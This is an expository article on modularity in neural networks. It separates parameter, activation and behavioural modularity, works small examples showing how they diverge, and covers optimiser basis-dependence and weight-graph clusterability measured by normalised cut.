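# Modularity in neural networks: parameters, activations and behaviour

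## What modularity means in a neural network

A neural network is modular if it divides into parts that do different jobs. When researchers write that "the model has a separate module for arithmetic", they may mean any of three things. Parameter modularity would mean that some of the network's parameters, the numbers set by training, serve arithmetic while others serve everything else. Activation modularity would mean that arithmetic occupies its own portion of the network's internal activity while it works on an input. Behavioural modularity would mean only that someone can change or delete the model's arithmetic without affecting its other abilities. A network can have one of these properties without the others.

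Published claims of modularity often don't specify whether they concern parameters, activations or behaviour. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) argue that language models come to share the modular organisation of the human brain, with largely separate neurons for language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Their evidence comes from replacing the activity of chosen neurons and counting wrong answers, so it concerns activations and behaviour, although the word "architecture" suggests the connections between neurons. Someone who wanted to delete a model's physical reasoning by editing its parameters would need further evidence.

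### The parts of a network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another using neurons, which many papers call units. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes on the sum, often after replacing a negative sum with zero. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and inputs 3 and 1 passes on 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. With inputs 1 and 4, the sum is −2, so a neuron that replaces negative sums with zero passes on 0.

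The weights 2 and −1 are parameters. Training sets them through small adjustments that reduce the network's errors on examples, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The 5 and the 0 are activations, each specific to one input. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer receives the activations of the layer before it. A layer of 100 neurons can connect to another layer of 100 through as many as 10,000 weights.

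A network's behaviour is its mapping from inputs to outputs on a stated set of inputs. A network that adds correctly whenever both numbers are below 100 may still fail on larger numbers. Behavioural modularity means that the abilities visible in the outputs do not depend on one another, for stated inputs and under stated changes to the model. The choice of inputs matters because a model that has lost its knowledge of chemistry might still answer every school question about history but fail on questions about the history of chemistry.

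Activations can be divided into subspaces, which are sets of directions in the space of activations that need not line up with single neurons. Suppose one neuron holds temperature plus humidity and another holds temperature minus humidity, so that a temperature of 5 and a humidity of 2 give activations of 7 and 3. Each neuron mixes the two quantities, but the sum of the activations depends only on temperature, because humidity cancels out, and their difference depends only on humidity. On a plane with one axis per neuron, temperature runs along one diagonal and humidity along the other, and each diagonal is a subspace. Describing the same point by its position along the diagonals is a change of basis.

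Ablating part of a network means setting it to zero, or to some neutral value, and seeing what fails. Removing the temperature diagonal from (7, 3) leaves (2, −2), so later neurons can still recover the humidity of 2 but get a temperature of 0. Removing the humidity diagonal instead leaves (5, 5), which preserves the temperature but loses the humidity. This pattern, in which damage to one part impairs function A but spares B and damage to another part impairs B but spares A, is called a double dissociation. Neuroscientists have long treated it as the best evidence for separate mechanisms, though critics dispute how much it proves.

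In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two neurons can hold three features if the three directions lie 120 degrees apart. A feature at strength 1 then also produces a value of −0.5 along each of the other two directions, and later neurons can remove this error by replacing negative values with zero. This works as long as the features rarely occur together, because when two features at strength 1 do, each reads as only 0.5.

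Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that a network with such crowded neurons can still be modular, because whether single neurons are specialised is a separate question from whether the computation is modular. A part is specialised to the degree that it serves one function rather than several. A rotation can spread two independent computations over every neuron in a layer and keep their subspaces distinct, as in the weather example. Superposition describes how features share space. Finding out whether one computation can be disrupted while another is spared requires an intervention, because the question is causal.

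### Why people want modules

The best-known general account of modularity is Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which compares two watchmakers whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so an interruption destroys only the one he is working on. Simon estimates that if there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, Tempus takes about four thousand times as long as Hora to finish a watch.

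Simon's more exact idea is the nearly decomposable system, whose subsystems interact weakly but not negligibly. His example is a building with perfect insulation around the outside, good insulation between rooms and poor insulation between the cubicles in each room. Heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j at a rate r<sub>ij</sub> per degree of temperature difference. This rate is large for neighbouring cubicles within a room and at most some small number ε for cubicles in different rooms. After a few hours, the cubicles in each room have reached the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is nearly uniform. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, when one thermometer per room is enough to track the building's temperature.

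An observer can therefore study one room and ignore the details of the rest, which is why near decomposability helps understanding. Near decomposability is a matter of degree, since fewer systems qualify when ε must be smaller. Simon also conceded that complex systems without this structure may largely escape our observation and understanding, which would make the world look more modular than it is. His argument only partly applies to neural networks. The coefficients in the building determine how fast the rooms influence one another, but a small weight in a network can multiply a large activation, so a weak connection does not guarantee weak influence.

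The practical hopes are much the same, though. If a network has modules, a researcher can work out what one part does before understanding the rest. The survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023) connects modules with repair, since engineers can update one piece or trace a fault to its source when different knowledge sits in different modules. Similarly, a developer who wants a model without knowledge of dangerous pathogens would like to delete one part and know in advance what else will stop working. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) point out that separate weights also protect old abilities during further training, because changing the weights for one function leaves the others alone. They also want networks to reuse modules. A network that sends both a·b and (c + d)·e through the same multiplier can learn multiplication once,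 from all the relevant examples.

Psychology's idea of a module comes mainly from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. Fodor listed nine marks of a mental module and held that a system must have most of them to an appreciable degree to count as one. The most important, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), is informational encapsulation, which means that the system cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind while it processes an input. For example, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with different arrowheads look unequal even to a viewer who has just measured them, because the viewer's knowledge does not reach the visual system. Other marks, such as speed and innateness, have no obvious counterpart in a trained network.

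The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two further properties that matter more for networks. A system is dissociable if damage can disable it with little effect on other systems, as when a brain injury leaves someone unable to recognise faces but otherwise largely unaffected. It is strongly localised if it has a circumscribed piece of neural circuitry that serves nothing else. Fodor thought that perception and language were modular but that reasoning and belief formation were not. Han and colleagues claim that three kinds of reasoning rely on separate neurons, but their idea of a module is much less demanding than Fodor's.

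### What to divide, where to intervene, where to measure

Anyone who tests for modularity has to make these three choices, which are easy to overlook because a single word such as "ablation" can imply all of them. The logic was in use before it was applied to networks. *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* treats parts A and B of a mental process as modules if each is separately modifiable. The evidence is a pair of experimental manipulations, one that influences A but not B and one that does the reverse. An experimenter could identify the parts correctly and still choose a manipulation that affects both, or a measure that mixes them.

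An ablation study usually divides a network's activations into groups, intervenes on one group and measures the model's behaviour. Han and colleagues, for example, start from pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimate how much each neuron matters to the task by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two problems by how strongly a small change in that activation would shift the model's preference between the two answers. They then pick the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replace their activations with the values from the altered problem, and measure the model's accuracy on another task.

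Csordás and colleagues divide the parameters instead. They freeze a trained network and learn a mask that assigns 0 or 1 to every weight, keeping only those needed for a chosen subtask, A. Running the masked network on A and another subtask, B, shows whether those weights are enough to perform each one. Inverting the mask removes those weights, which shows whether they are necessary for A but not for B. The measure is again accuracy, so the test links parameters to behaviour without measuring activations.

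Some tests of modularity change a network's input and measure the effect on its activations, without using its outputs. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two densely connected halves with adjustable links between them, and gave each half its own image of a handwritten digit. For one measure, they held one digit fixed, varied the other, and computed how similar the activations in a given half remained.

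One study can also use different tests for different models. In recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves, Saha and colleagues set a subspace to zero at every step and measure accuracy on the tasks. For existing vision and language models, they find each input's nearest neighbours within a subspace and count how many share the relevant property, such as scene or artistic style. The neighbour test shows how the activations are arranged, but it is weaker evidence about what the model would do without the subspace.

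*Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) takes up a proposal by Hod Lipson, who held that measuring modularity requires a quantitative definition of function. He proposed measuring how much the function depends on one part of a system, and then how much that dependence itself depends on elements outside the part. For two neurons with activations h<sub>i</sub> and h<sub>j</sub>, the second measurement corresponds to the second derivative ∂²L/∂h<sub>i</sub>∂h<sub>j</sub>, where L is the loss, the error score that training reduces. If L = h<sub>1</sub>² + h<sub>2</sub>², this derivative is zero, and the effect of changing one neuron is the same whatever the other is doing. It is 1 if L = h<sub>1</sub>h<sub>2</sub>, because the effect of changing either neuron then depends on the activation of the other.

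### "Structural" and "functional"

Most papers sort these tests into structural and functional ones. "Structural" nearly always refers to the weights. Lange and colleagues describe structural approaches, which look for sub-networks with dense connections inside and sparse connections between them, and functional approaches, which look at activations or the information in them. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) makes the same distinction using one formula, a score Q that is high when links within groups are stronger than expected by chance. Q measures structural modularity when applied to a network's recurrent weights and functional modularity when applied to the correlations between its neurons' activities.

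"Functional" is harder to pin down, as the last column of this table shows.

| Test | Divides | Intervenes on | Measures | Authors' word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron ablation, Han and colleagues | neurons | activations | accuracy | functional |
| Subspace ablation, Saha and colleagues | subspaces | activations | accuracy | functional |
| Weight masks, Csordás and colleagues | weights | weights | accuracy | functional |
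| Fixed-digit correlation, Béna and Goodman | two halves of the network | inputs | activations | functional |
| Q on activity correlations | neurons | nothing | activations | functional |
| Q on recurrent weights | neurons | nothing | weights | structural |

Csordás and colleagues define a functional module as a set of weights that performs a chosen function. They treat neurons as mere wires because two functions can pass through the same neuron and use different weights, so they hold that only an analysis of the weights will find the modules. Lange and colleagues list the same work under structural modularity. Both labels are correct, since "structural" refers to the weights that the test divides and "functional" refers to what those weights are for.

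In 2021, Béna and Goodman compared modularity to beauty in art, which everyone values and nobody can define exactly. They use "functional" for a sub-network's ability to do a subtask independently, and their 2021 measures covered all three readings. They counted the weights that a mask retained in each half, correlated activations, and retrained the final connections to see how well each half could name a digit. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) dropped the masks and added ablation.

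The word "functional" is ambiguous even when it refers only to activations. Lange and colleagues distinguish upstream measures, which group neurons that respond similarly to changes in the input, from downstream measures, which group neurons that affect the output similarly. An upstream measure would group two neurons that both respond to dogs, but a downstream measure would separate them if one raised the score for "dog" and the other the score for "outdoors".

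Engineers also use "modular" to describe a network's design before training. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) cautions that separating modules in the architecture does not guarantee that they take on meaningful roles. Sun and Guyon observe that authors usually keep only one or two of the properties associated with modules, such as reusability, replaceability or limited interaction. Their own definition requires only that a thing can be broken down into sub-entities, so it counts a single layer as a module and almost every neural network as modular.

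## Small networks in which the three notions disagree

Even a network with two hidden neurons (neurons between the inputs and the outputs) can be modular in one sense but not in another. Our example has two inputs, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, and no nonlinearity. The first weight matrix, W<sub>1</sub> = diag(2, 3), sends 2x<sub>1</sub> to one hidden neuron and 3x<sub>2</sub> to the other. The second, W<sub>2</sub>, is the identity matrix, which copies the hidden activations to the outputs. The network therefore computes y = (2x<sub>1</sub>, 3x<sub>2</sub>). Function A is the first output, 2x<sub>1</sub>, and function B is the second, 3x<sub>2</sub>.

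In this baseline network, all three notions agree. Four of the eight weights are zero, and the other four form two chains that share no neurons. For the input (1, 1), the output is (2, 3). Deleting the first hidden neuron gives (0, 3) and deleting the second gives (2, 0), which is a double dissociation. Small changes to the network, its inputs or its readout can break the agreement.

### A rotated hidden layer

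Let R be a rotation by 45 degrees, with rows (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). We can replace W<sub>1</sub> with RW<sub>1</sub>, and W<sub>2</sub> with the transpose of R. The transpose reverses the rotation, so the new network gives the same output as the old one for every input.

The hidden neurons, however, now hold (2x<sub>1</sub> − 3x<sub>2</sub>)/√2 and (2x<sub>1</sub> + 3x<sub>2</sub>)/√2, which for the input (1, 1) are −0.71 and 3.54. Deleting the first neuron changes the output from (2, 3) to (2.5, 2.5), because both outputs become the average of the two correct answers. Deleting the second gives (−0.5, 0.5), so each deletion disrupts both functions.

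Ablating a direction works much better than ablating a neuron. Changing x<sub>1</sub> moves both neurons by the same amount, so function A lies along the direction (0.71, 0.71). Function B lies along (−0.71, 0.71). Removing A's direction from the hidden activations leaves (−2.12, 2.12), which the second layer turns into (0, 3), the same output the baseline network produced when it lost its first neuron. An experimenter would therefore call the rotated network entangled after ablating neurons but modular after ablating the right directions. Saha and colleagues found trained networks of this kind.

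The parameters are harder to classify. All eight weights are now nonzero, so every hidden neuron connects to both inputs and both outputs, and the best normalised cut is above zero, whereas it was zero for the baseline network. Yet each weight still serves only one function. The weights leaving x<sub>1</sub> and those entering the first output belong to A, and zeroing these four gives (0, 3) again. Parameter modularity can mean weak connections between parts or separate weights for separate computations, and the rotated network has only the second. Csordás and colleagues had such cases in mind when they treated neurons as wires that only carry signals.

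That division of the weights can disappear when the network has an extra layer. Inserting a middle matrix diag(1, 3) into the baseline network makes it compute (2x<sub>1</sub>, 9x<sub>2</sub>). Rotating both hidden layers then turns the middle matrix into one with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), in which every weight contributes to both functions. Zeroing its top-left entry, for example, changes the output for (1, 1) from (2, 9) to (3, 8). The two computations are still separate in the parameters, because the matrix is the sum of two simpler ones, one with 0.5 in every position, which carries A, and one with rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1.5), which carries B.

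Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* that multiplying the first layer of a linear network by any invertible matrix g, not only a rotation, leaves the network's function unchanged if the second layer undoes it with g<sup>−1</sup>. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom this gives in two-layer linear networks. They found weights that perfectly solved a task that places items in a hierarchy, while the items' hidden activations traced the outline of an elephant.

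Training's usual preference for small weights narrows the choice of network but doesn't pick out the unmixed neurons. Braun and colleagues proved that minimising the sum of the squared weights fixes how similar the hidden activations are for any two inputs, but leaves the hidden layer free to rotate. The squared weights add up to 15 in both the baseline network and its rotated version. The lowest possible total for this function is 10, which a network reaches with weights of √2 and √3 in both layers, and every rotation of that network has the same total. Robustness to noise in the parameters also forces the similarities to reflect the task, whereas robustness to noise in the inputs does not. Rotating the hidden layer preserves the similarities in either case.

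### One weight with two jobs

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, apply the same weights at every position in a text. A minimal version has a left and a right position and a single weight w:

y<sub>left</sub> = w x<sub>left</sub>, y<sub>right</sub> = w x<sub>right</sub>

With w = 1 and both inputs equal to 1, both outputs are 1. Each position has its own activation. Zeroing the left activation changes the left output to 0 and leaves the right output at 1, and zeroing the right activation does the reverse. The two positions are therefore completely separate when judged by ablating activations.

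We now train the left output towards a target of 2, with the loss ½(y<sub>left</sub> − 2)² and a step size of 0.5. The gradient is (1 − 2)·1 = −1, so w moves from 1 to 1.5. The left output rises to 1.5, halfway to its target, and the right output also rises to 1.5, although the loss doesn't include it. If the right input had been 4, the right output would have risen from 4 to 6. This is a side effect of the reuse that Csordás and colleagues want from modules, since anything learned on the left immediately applies on the right.

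The spillover can be predicted from the gradients. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the empirical neural tangent kernel, which is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output for two inputs, taken with respect to all the parameters. It measures how similarly the two outputs respond to a tiny change in the parameters. Here the gradients are x<sub>left</sub> and x<sub>right</sub>, so the kernel is 1, and the right output moves by the step size times the kernel times the left output's error, which is 0.5. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies a similar term to language model fine-tuning.

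The same calculation for the baseline network gives a kernel of zero between functions A and B. It is also zero for the rotated network, because the weights entering the two outputs, (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), are perpendicular. One step of gradient descent on A therefore leaves B unchanged, even though every hidden neuron mixes the two.

### Correlated inputs

If the two inputs to the baseline network correlate at 0.9, as height and weight might in a medical dataset, the hidden activations 2x<sub>1</sub> and 3x<sub>2</sub> also correlate at 0.9, because multiplying by a positive number does not change a correlation. The two neurons share no weights, and deleting one still has no effect on the other's output. A method that groups neurons by correlated activity would nevertheless put them in the same module.

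The opposite error is just as easy to produce. Suppose both first-layer weights were 2 and the inputs had equal variance. After the 45-degree rotation, the hidden neurons would hold √2(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>) and √2(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>), which are uncorrelated however strongly the inputs correlate. Deleting either neuron would still damage both functions.

Methods that choose subspaces by variance also give misleading results when inputs are correlated. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a layer by its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. They compute these from the average products of activations over a dataset, so the directions depend on the data. If the baseline network's inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance, the principal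 components line up with A and B. At a correlation of 0.9, the leading component is 57 degrees from the first neuron's axis and accounts for 96% of the variance. Removing it turns (2, 3) into roughly (0.06, −0.04), so both functions fail even though the network's two halves have no connections between them.

In the extreme case, x<sub>1</sub> equals x<sub>2</sub> on every input in the dataset. A network with crossed connections, which computes (2x<sub>2</sub>, 3x<sub>1</sub>), would then give the same outputs as the baseline network on that dataset. Zhao and colleagues call changes that preserve the outputs only on particular data data-dependent symmetries. They are one reason to state the set of inputs in any claim about behaviour.

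### A joint readout

The remaining network keeps the baseline's two chains but multiplies their results, so that y = 2x<sub>1</sub> · 3x<sub>2</sub>. For (1, 1) the output is 6. The chains share no weights or activations, and their activations are independent when the inputs are. But zeroing either hidden neuron makes the output 0 for every input, so damage to the part that handles x<sub>1</sub> also stops the network from responding to x<sub>2</sub>. Lipson's proposal is meant to detect this kind of dependence.

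The result depends on what replaces the missing activation. If the experimenter fixes the first neuron at 2, its value when x<sub>1</sub> = 1, the network computes 6x<sub>2</sub>, which still depends on x<sub>2</sub> but no longer on x<sub>1</sub>. Ablating to zero would suggest that the two abilities depend on each other, while ablating to a typical value would suggest that at least part of each survives without the other.

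Products of this kind are common in practice. *GaugeQuant* (2026) describes the gated layers of transformers, in which one set of activations passes through a nonlinearity and then multiplies another set, neuron by neuron.

### Which conclusions carry over

| Network | Parameters | Activations | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | separate | separate neurons | separate |
| Rotated | connected throughout, though each weight serves one function | mixed neurons, separate subspaces | separate when a direction is ablated, not when a neuron is |
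| Shared weight | not separate | separate | separate under ablation of activations, not under training |
| Correlated inputs | separate | separate under ablation, but correlated at 0.9 | separate |
| Joint readout | separate | separate | not separate when either neuron is zeroed |

Modularity in the parameters guarantees modularity in activations and behaviour when two modules have separate inputs and outputs and no connections between them. Bushnaq and colleagues consider a network of two modules with their own inputs, whose outputs are concatenated. They divide the parameters into those inside module 1, those inside module 2 and those that connect the modules, and set the connecting ones to zero. Ablating or editing anything inside one module then cannot affect the other's output on any input. This guarantee does not apply to the joint readout because its modules do not have separate outputs.

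Further training can also break modularity, unless something holds the weights between modules at zero. For example, if we train the baseline network's first output towards 3 on the input (1, 1), the gradient for the absent connection from the second hidden neuron to the first output is −3. With a step size of 0.05, a single step raises that weight from 0 to 0.15, which makes the network slightly less modular.

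The other inferences require extra assumptions. Clean ablations of activations do not imply separate parameters, as the network with the shared weight shows, and separable behaviour does not imply separate neurons, as the rotated network shows. Correlation between activations is neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared mechanism.

### Removable entanglement and true sharing

The rotated network and the shared-weight network each look entangled under at least one of the three notions, but a change of basis can separate only the rotated one. Multiplying its hidden layer by the transpose of R, and adjusting the next layer to match, recovers two separate chains without changing the outputs. In the shared-weight network, writing w as a product of two numbers or rescaling the activations still leaves both outputs dependent on the same product. Separating them would require a second weight,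 and therefore a different architecture.

Whether removable entanglement matters during training depends on the optimiser. Suppose we train the first output of the baseline and rotated networks towards 3 on the input (1, 0), ignoring the second output. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the first step changes function A from 2x<sub>1</sub> to 2.52x<sub>1</sub> in both networks. Adam instead divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so its first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the full step size. Function A becomes 2.31x<sub>1</sub> in the baseline network but 2.44x<sub>1</sub> in the rotated one.

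So the two networks started out computing the same function and now compute different ones. If the rotation had been 30 degrees instead of 45, the Adam step would also have moved the second output for this input from 0 to about 0.04, whereas gradient descent would have left it at 0.

Gradient descent is in general rotation-equivariant. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) defines this to mean that if the initial parameters are rotated, the whole training path rotates with them. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that Adam lacks this property and is equivariant only to reorderings of the parameters. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) traces the failure to Adam's squaring of each gradient entry, because squaring and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and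 then squaring. Flipping signs also preserves equivariance, since squaring removes the signs. Adding weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, does not change which optimisers have the property.

Singh tested this on two-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 47. Each experiment trained two networks on the same data in the same order. Their initial attention weights differed only by rotations that cancel, so both computed the same function at the start. A control pair initially differed by one part in ten million, to show how far apart rounding errors alone would drive two copies. Under Adam, the rotated pair diverged at the first step, by four orders of magnitude more than the control pair. By the end of training, the products of weights that determine where the model attends differed by 56%. Under stochastic gradient descent, the rotated networks stayed as close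 as the control pair. They also stayed close under a version of Adam that uses one shared scale for all the weights.

Adam therefore gives single neurons a special status that the function itself does not give them. The 2024 paper *From Attention to Activation* reports that optimisers like Adam produce extreme activations in individual channels of a transformer, and that computing Adam's running averages in a rotated basis largely removes them. This is evidence that the neuron axes matter to training, but it does not show that Adam gives each function its own neurons.

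Rotations don't affect gradient descent, but some other changes that preserve the function do. Suppose the baseline network's first hidden activation is multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weight is divided by 10. The same training step, with a step size of 0.1, now changes function A from 2x<sub>1</sub> to about 42x<sub>1</sub>. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) makes the corresponding point about transformers, where rescaling an attention head's weights can change the size of its gradients, and even how the heads rank by gradient, without changing the outputs. A score that finds modules by the size of weights or gradients may therefore partly measure an arbitrary choice of scale.

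### Where real networks allow a change of basis

Most networks apply a nonlinearity to each hidden neuron separately, which removes much of the freedom to rotate the hidden activations. The usual example is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If ReLU follows the first layer, the baseline network still turns (1, 1) into (2, 3). In the rotated network, ReLU changes the hidden activations from (−0.71, 3.54) to (0, 3.54). The output becomes (2.5, 2.5), the same wrong answer as before, because setting the first neuron's activation to zero has the same effect as deleting the neuron.

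Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of basis before a nonlinearity can be undone by another change after it. Any invertible matrix works if there is no nonlinearity, but with ReLU the only options are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. They checked this on a small image classifier by transforming one layer, freezing everything up to it and retraining the rest. Accuracy fell far less after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

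They also found that rotating the basis made units less interpretable in a standard image network, but not in networks without a nonlinearity at the rotated layer. This gives some justification for looking for modules among single neurons in a ReLU layer. But a ReLU layer can still learn to spread a function over many neurons, so the function need not have neurons of its own.

The restriction to reordering and rescaling has exceptions. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that two ReLU neurons active on exactly the same inputs behave like a linear pair on that data, so some mixing becomes possible. For instance, when both inputs are positive, the first neuron of the baseline network can store 2x<sub>1</sub> + 3x<sub>2</sub>, and the output layer can subtract the second neuron's value to recover 2x<sub>1</sub>. The result can be wrong when an input is negative. At (−1, 1), the baseline network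 with ReLU gives (0, 3), while the mixed version gives (−2, 3).

Adding spare neurons can also change a network's activations without changing its output on any input. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied ReLU networks that compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is. Splitting a neuron into copies that divide its outgoing weight between them preserves the function, as does adding neurons whose effects on the output cancel. By adding a neuron with no effect on the output, duplicating it and rescaling the copies, they produced networks with the same function but nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity between hidden activations. An analyst might mistake such a neuron for a link between two functions when it serves neither. Theiss and colleagues give conditions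 under which minimising the size of the weights removes this freedom.

Attention weights can be rotated more freely without changing the network's function. An attention head compares a query vector from one position with a key vector from another to set how much information moves between them, then passes value vectors through an output matrix. Only the product of the query and key matrices and the product of the value and output matrices affect the output. Multiplying one matrix in each pair by any invertible matrix therefore leaves the function unchanged, provided the other matrix is adjusted to cancel the change. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2025 theorem that these changes, together with reordering the heads, are the only ones that preserve the function of ordinary attention, outside a negligible set of special cases.

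Rotary position encoding, which many current language models use, is the main exception. It rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions. This rotation comes between the query and key matrices, so most changes to them no longer cancel. Tran and colleagues show that the changes that still cancel rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates separately. For a head with 128 dimensions, these changes have 128 adjustable numbers instead of 16,384. Rotary encoding does not restrict the changes that cancel in the value-output product. The older sinusoidal encoding adds position information to the input before attention begins, so it does not restrict the changes in either product.

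A rotation cannot pass through the gated layers that *GaugeQuant* describes, because the nonlinearity and the multiplication both act on one neuron at a time. But one can rotate the residual stream, the running total of activations that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. *ARO* (2026) notes that this works in models with RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, provided that the same rotation applies to the input embeddings, every layer and the output head. A researcher who wants to disentangle two functions this way must therefore use a single rotation for the whole network.

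## Grouping neurons by the strength of their connections

The oldest way to look for modules in a trained network is to group neurons that have strong connections to each other, regardless of what the network computes. The usual reference is *Clusterability in Neural Networks* by Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), which grew out of *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). The method uses only the weights, so a researcher can apply it without input data or prior knowledge of the network's functions.

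### From weights to groups

Every neuron, including the inputs and outputs, becomes a node in a graph. An edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight between them, so weights of −3 and 3 count the same. A neuron's degree is the total strength of its edges, and the volume of a group X, written vol(X), is the sum of its neurons' degrees.

The normalised cut, or n-cut, scores a division of the graph into k groups:

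n-cut(X<sub>1</sub>, …, X<sub>k</sub>) = Σ<sub>i</sub> cut(X<sub>i</sub>) / vol(X<sub>i</sub>)

Here cut(X<sub>i</sub>) is the total strength of the edges that lead out of group i. Each term is the probability that a walker leaves the group in one step, if it starts at a neuron in the group chosen in proportion to degree and follows one of that neuron's edges chosen in proportion to strength. A low n-cut therefore means that most of the connection strength stays within groups. Without the denominators, the division with the lowest total cut would often just split off one weakly connected neuron. The denominators discourage this because a neuron on its own always contributes 1, the maximum, since all its edges lead out.

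The baseline network from the rotation example has edges of strength 2 and 1 in one chain and 3 and 1 in the other. No edge joins {x<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>1</sub>} to {x<sub>2</sub>, h<sub>2</sub>, y<sub>2</sub>}, so the n-cut of this division is 0. The 45-degree rotation leaves the outputs unchanged for every input, but it creates edges with a total strength of 4.95 between the two groups, whose volumes are now 9.19 and 10.61. The n-cut rises to 4.95/9.19 + 4.95/10.61, or about 1.005, and no other division into two groups has a lower one. A random division of a large, evenly connected network has roughly the same n-cut.

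Much of the difference comes from taking absolute values. In the rotated network, x<sub>2</sub> reaches y<sub>1</sub> by two paths, whose contributions, −2.12 · 0.71 and 2.12 · 0.71, cancel exactly. The graph records both paths as strong connections.

A real network has far too many possible divisions to try them all, so *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* uses spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem:

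1. Put the edge strengths in a matrix A and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D, and compute the normalised Laplacian, D<sup>−1</sup>(D − A).
2. Find the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, and strongly connected neurons tend to get similar numbers.
3. Treat each neuron's k numbers as its coordinates, and group nearby points with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

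In the baseline network, the two smallest eigenvalues are both 0, and their eigenvectors are constant along each chain. The three neurons of a chain therefore map to the same point, and k-means recovers the two chains. In less cleanly separated networks, the algorithm may miss the best division, so the n-cut of the division it finds is an upper bound on the lowest possible n-cut.

### Comparison with shuffled weights

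An algorithm that has to return four groups will return four, even if the network has no such structure. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) raises this as a general problem with graph partitioning. To address it, Filan and colleagues randomly shuffle the weights within each layer, cluster the shuffled network and compare its n-cut with that of the original. Shuffling preserves the size of each layer, the number of zeros and the distribution of weights, but not how the weights are arranged.

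This gives two measures. Absolute clusterability is the n-cut itself, and relative clusterability is how the n-cut compares with those of the shuffled copies. The two can disagree in either direction. A network with many layers can have a low n-cut because dividing it into groups of consecutive layers cuts only a small share of the connection weight, but its shuffled copies will then have n-cuts about as low. A network can also have a slightly lower n-cut than every one of its shuffled copies and still have strong connections between its groups.

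The 2020 experiments used small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. After 20 passes through the data, the training procedure gradually pruned the network, setting weights to zero until only 10% remained. Some training runs also used dropout, which sets random activations to zero. Each row of the table gives the average n-cut over ten networks, with the neurons divided into four groups. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST of images of clothing, and CIFAR-10 of small photographs.

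| Dataset | Dropout | n-cut of trained networks | n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

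Two hundred untrained networks all scored between 2.3 and 2.45. Most of the trained networks are clearly clusterable in the relative sense, but even the best average, 1.73, means that a walker leaves its group on 43% of steps. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* calls the networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The result is weakest for networks trained on the photographs in CIFAR-10, where five of the ten trained without dropout were less clusterable than all their own shuffles.

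Dropout lowered the n-cut on every dataset, with or without pruning. This is surprising, since one might expect dropout to make neurons spread their weights over many inputs in case some of them drop out. Pruning also reliably lowered the n-cut, but part of that drop comes from sparsity alone, which is why the shuffled copies score about 2.0 rather than 2.3 or more.

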